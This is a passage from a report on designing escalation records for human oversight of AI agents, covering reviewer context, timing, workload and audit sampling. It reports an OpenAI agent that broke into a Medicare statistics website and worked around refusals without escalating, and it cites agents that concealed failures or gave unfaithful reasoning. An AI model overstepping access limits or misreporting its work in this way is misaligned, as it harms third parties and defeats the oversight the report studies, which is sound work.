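What triggered an escalation affects what the reviewer looks for. A rule about the number of deletions triggered the manager's request, and nobody had flagged the matches as doubtful. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes storing the exact policy clause behind each decision, so that whoever wrote the clause can trace a disputed case back to it.

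There is some direct evidence that organisations leave such explanations out. EU law requires online platforms to provide a statement of reasons when they restrict content. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The count is rough because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work.

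Two cases described earlier show why the record should contain the goal and the steps taken. Air traffic controllers sent a flight back towards a storm because the request for a new route reached them without the reason for it, and an agent in a biology laboratory got an acceptable figure by measuring one fly. The record should also show how far the agent has got, because a manager who does not know whether it has deleted none of the records or half of them cannot choose sensibly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every escalation identify the state it pauses.

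The San Francisco power cut is direct evidence that a missing answer has consequences, which supports recording the deadline and the default. The case for recording what is irreversible is inferred from the harm a mistake would do. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses reversibility and impact to decide which actions need approval.

The options should include asking for more information. *TRACE* (2026), a format for recording an agent's reasoning, allows a decision to be deferred, with a record of what information would help. The manager could have deferred the 41 doubtful pairs until the agent had compared dates of birth. TRACE's example is an imaginary flood rescue, so it does not show that people defer more wisely when a form includes that option.

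Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This is direct evidence that it matters when a person sees the system's recommendation. The claim that a later reviewer would judge better if they knew the order is an inference. The evidence for recording uncertainty comes from observations of mission control, where outgoing staff passed on doubts that a list of decisions would have left out.

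### What the reviewer saw

An escalation record should include what the system showed the person. Air France flight 447 is direct evidence for this, because its recorders did not store the airspeed displayed to the flying pilot. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate medical care, stores the time and a digital fingerprint of the information behind each decision, so that an auditor can reconstruct what information the system used. The person may have seen much less. In the deletion case, the manager had seen only five pairs of phone numbers, although the agent had compared all the numbers.

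The same problem suggests that the record should include what she opened and for how long, because the 55 seconds are only an upper limit on her reading time.

The record should include the number of cases waiting, because it indicates how much pressure the reviewer was under. In a demonstration in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), safety was highest when the system escalated fewer than all of its actions, because reviewers tired as escalations mounted. This result and the complacency experiments are good reason to think that workload affects reviewers' decisions. No one has tested whether knowing the workload makes later reviews fairer.

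### The decision and its consequences

A record needs more than a name to establish who was responsible. Agents can act for other agents, so the five-plane architecture links each record to the original request and to the records of the other agents involved. The record should also state what the decider had the authority to do, including the alternatives open to her. If the manager could only approve or reject the whole list, she could not have removed the 41 pairs even if she had noticed them. Reviews in administrative law depend on knowing who had the power to decide, and extending this to agents is an inference.

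The evidence on typed reasons from prescribing warnings is direct and discouraging. A useful reason includes a fact that somebody can check. The manager's reason mentions the backup, so a reviewer can confirm that the backup existed and ask whether she would have approved without it.

The record should also state the limits of the approval. Brandes points out that people read status words too broadly, so that "accepted" comes to mean "true". The manager approved one list, but a colleague might take this as approval of the matching method. AWS describes systems in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that fit it go ahead without a new request for approval. In such systems, each later action should link to the original approval, or a reader may assume that someone reviewed it separately.

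Nobody told customer service about the deletion, so the first employee to take the customer's call would probably have told him that he had never had an account. The Medicare case below is direct evidence for including this field in the record.

The record should include the outcome, because an approved action can still fail halfway. The outcome should go in a separate part that a reviewer can leave closed at first, to avoid the hindsight problem described earlier. This is also an inference.

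### Five separate times

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through emails and text messages released to parliament. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

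| Time to record | What happened at that time | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent acted | About 4 to 5 a.m., 19 June |
| Detection | Someone recognised the problem | By 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented it |
| Escalation | A message went to those responsible for the website | 2:42 a.m., 10 September |
| Acknowledgement | Someone there began to deal with it | 2:12 p.m., 11 September |
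| Decision | They settled whether the report was valid | 15 September |

The first gap lasted up to 54 days, the second at least 29 days, the third about 36 hours and the last about four days. Each had a different cause and needs a different remedy.

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed past activity after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents had attacked another company. The remedy in this case is better monitoring, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

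The second gap was partly a choice. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people. He added that it had learned to inform people even with partial information.

The third gap arose because OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, checked the inbox once a day, and the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. A telephone call might have cut this delay to minutes. The last gap included a weekend.

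If the record said only "government notified, 10 September", a reader might think that OpenAI had known for the whole period, or that the government knew on the tenth. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the breach did not come up. OpenAI's security team had documented it almost three weeks earlier. A record of who had learned what by the time of the meeting would show whether Altman knew about the breach.

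Times also need a time zone. The breach happened on 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and 19 June in eastern Australia. The reported delay of 84 days runs from the UTC date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. With Australian time used for both, the delay was just under 83 days. A day makes little difference here, but an error of an hour in the deletion case could make the approval appear to come before the request.

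Later findings can also contradict the first message. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The email may have accurately reflected what its writers knew at the time. To judge whether it did, a reviewer needs both versions with their dates, so people should be able to add to a record but not overwrite it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes enforcing this with database permissions that allow new entries but prohibit changes and deletions.

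### What many records show together

Suppose the company collects 1,000 escalation records and sorts them by how many cases were waiting. The numbers are invented.

| | 20 or fewer waiting | More than 20 waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 800 | 200 |
| Overrides | 64 (8%) | 4 (2%) |
| Median wait before anyone opened the request | 6 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Median time from opening to decision | 90 seconds | 15 seconds |

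If the requests were alike in both groups, reviewers would have overridden about 16 of the 200 in busy periods instead of 4. That suggests about 12 actions went ahead that reviewers would have stopped on a quieter day. No single record could show this, because each of the 12 looks like an ordinary approval.

However, the requests may have differed. One database failure might have produced a hundred harmless requests at once, which reviewers were right to approve quickly. The company can check this by comparing only requests with the same trigger.

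Without such comparisons, managers cannot tell whether a low override rate reflects careless reviewers or a reliable agent. They also should not set a target for the rate, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting a few harmless requests.

Very fast approvals are more informative when the software records how much there was to read. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word request takes two and a half minutes, so someone who approves it after five seconds has not read it through. That is worrying if the action is new and irreversible, but not if it is the tenth identical request of the day.

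The time a request waits before anyone opens it reflects staffing or routing, while the time from opening to decision depends more on the request and the reviewer. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests measuring which agent's arguments people reject most often and how long people take to decide when a request involves an unfamiliar model of equipment. AWS recommends looking for patterns of fatigue among reviewers and then changing which actions need approval.

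The records show how approved actions turned out but not what overridden actions would have done, so a company can count harmful approvals more easily than needless overrides. To estimate the number of needless overrides, it could have specialists decide a sample of overridden cases again without seeing the first decision.

### Cases that nobody escalated

Escalation records cannot show the cases a system should have escalated but didn't. When websites refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests, it looked for ways around the refusals instead of asking a person, so even a complete record of its escalations would have contained nothing about the breach.

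A random sample of the actions an agent did not escalate can reveal common errors. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and escalates 200. People inspect a random 300 of the remaining 9,800 and find nothing wrong. If 1 percent of those actions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 98 errors a month.

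Random sampling will probably miss rare disasters. If one run in a million involves a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1 percent chance of including one. A company would do better to search for warning signs, such as an agent that keeps trying after a website refuses it. In its own search, OpenAI first reviewed billions of runs and later spent over $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Storing a count of refusals with every run would probably have made the search cheaper, though nobody has tested this.

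### Extra work and late reasons

A long record need not add much work at the worst time, as clumsy automation does. In the deletion case, the manager typed nine words, and software or the agent supplied almost everything else. A company can reduce the typing further by asking for a reason only when an action is hard to undo or the reviewer overrides the recommendation. In an emergency, it can store the conversation as it happens and let people add their reasons afterwards, clearly marked with the later time.

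Reasons recorded after a decision are less reliable. Brandes argues that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation. Companies could borrow a rule from American courts, which let a government agency elaborate later on the reason it gave for a decision but not supply a new one. Under this rule, the manager could later explain that she expected the backup to last a year, but a claim that she had checked the phone numbers would be a new reason, and the record of what she opened contradicts it.

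### An agent's account of itself

Much of the record comes from the agent, whose account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or concealed failures in their reports. Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own behaviour a poor substitute for an audit, because a coherent explanation can contain errors that are hard to detect.

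The record should therefore keep the agent's statements apart from what other software logged. Suppose the agent told the manager that it had compared phone numbers in all 412 pairs, but the database log showed only 371 comparisons. A reviewer could not rely on the statement to establish what the agent did, but would still need it to judge the manager's decision, because it shows what she had read.

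*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record calling something "verified" also state who or what checked it, on what evidence, and how independent the checker was of the agent. A second copy of the same model rereading the list would be much weaker support than a customer confirming that he had two accounts.

People may also lose track of which words an AI system wrote. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that he did not think OpenAI had used AI to write its email to Services Australia, but said the company would check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported days later that AI had written parts of the email and that people had reviewed the final text. A record of who or what drafted the email and who checked it would have settled the question immediately.

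### Blame and privacy

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Passi and Singh apply the term to people who supervise AI agents and are formally accountable for work they can't properly see.

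An entry with only the manager's name, "approved" and a time makes this more likely, because it records only her part in the failure. The full record also contains the company's part, including the permission to delete, the misleading summary and the 23 waiting requests. Organisations can leave out their own part because people don't think to record how the organisation shaped a decision, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity.

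A fuller record can still harm the reviewer. An employer could quote the 55 seconds in a disciplinary hearing and ignore the queue. The fields about the organisation should therefore be compulsory, and the reviewer should be able to read the record and add to it. Fear of blame can also make records less accurate. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, classified events favourably or falsified entries.

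A complete copy of the manager's screen would also raise a privacy problem, because it would include customers' names and addresses and could remain after the company had deleted the original records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends showing each reader only what they need. A customer would see the action that affected them, the basis given for it and how to get it corrected, while an auditor would see versions, permissions and overrides.

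ClinGuard stores pointers to patient data and a fingerprint of the context. A fingerprint can show whether data have changed, but nobody can reconstruct the original data from it. If the company kept only fingerprints of the deleted customer records, a reviewer could not find out which details the manager had seen. For irreversible actions, it is safer to keep a restricted copy for a fixed period and then delete it.

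### Tests of such records

No published trial appears to have tested whether a record of this kind helps people judge escalations better than an ordinary log does. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications that use language models, says that human oversight mechanisms are generally widely specified, but that independent evaluations of them have mostly used simulated conditions. The hospital trial of I-PASS is the closest comparison, but it tested handovers between people in combination with training, and it measured patient safety.

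Brandes tested how well software can check a decision record. He took three invented records and made 164 damaged versions, each with one defect. The basic check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of appeal were empty. More elaborate checks can catch more defects, but a false record can pass them all. If a company reports that all its escalation records are complete, it may therefore have shown only that the required fields are present.

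A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could prepare 40 escalations, half with decisions that specialists had judged sound without knowing the outcomes and half with decisions they had judged unsound, with the same mix of good and bad outcomes in each half. They could then give one group of reviewers the ordinary logs and another the full records. If the full records work, the second group should tell sound decisions from unsound ones more often, and the outcomes should influence their judgments less. The researchers should also time the reviewers, because an organisation that needs an hour to read each record will review very few of them.
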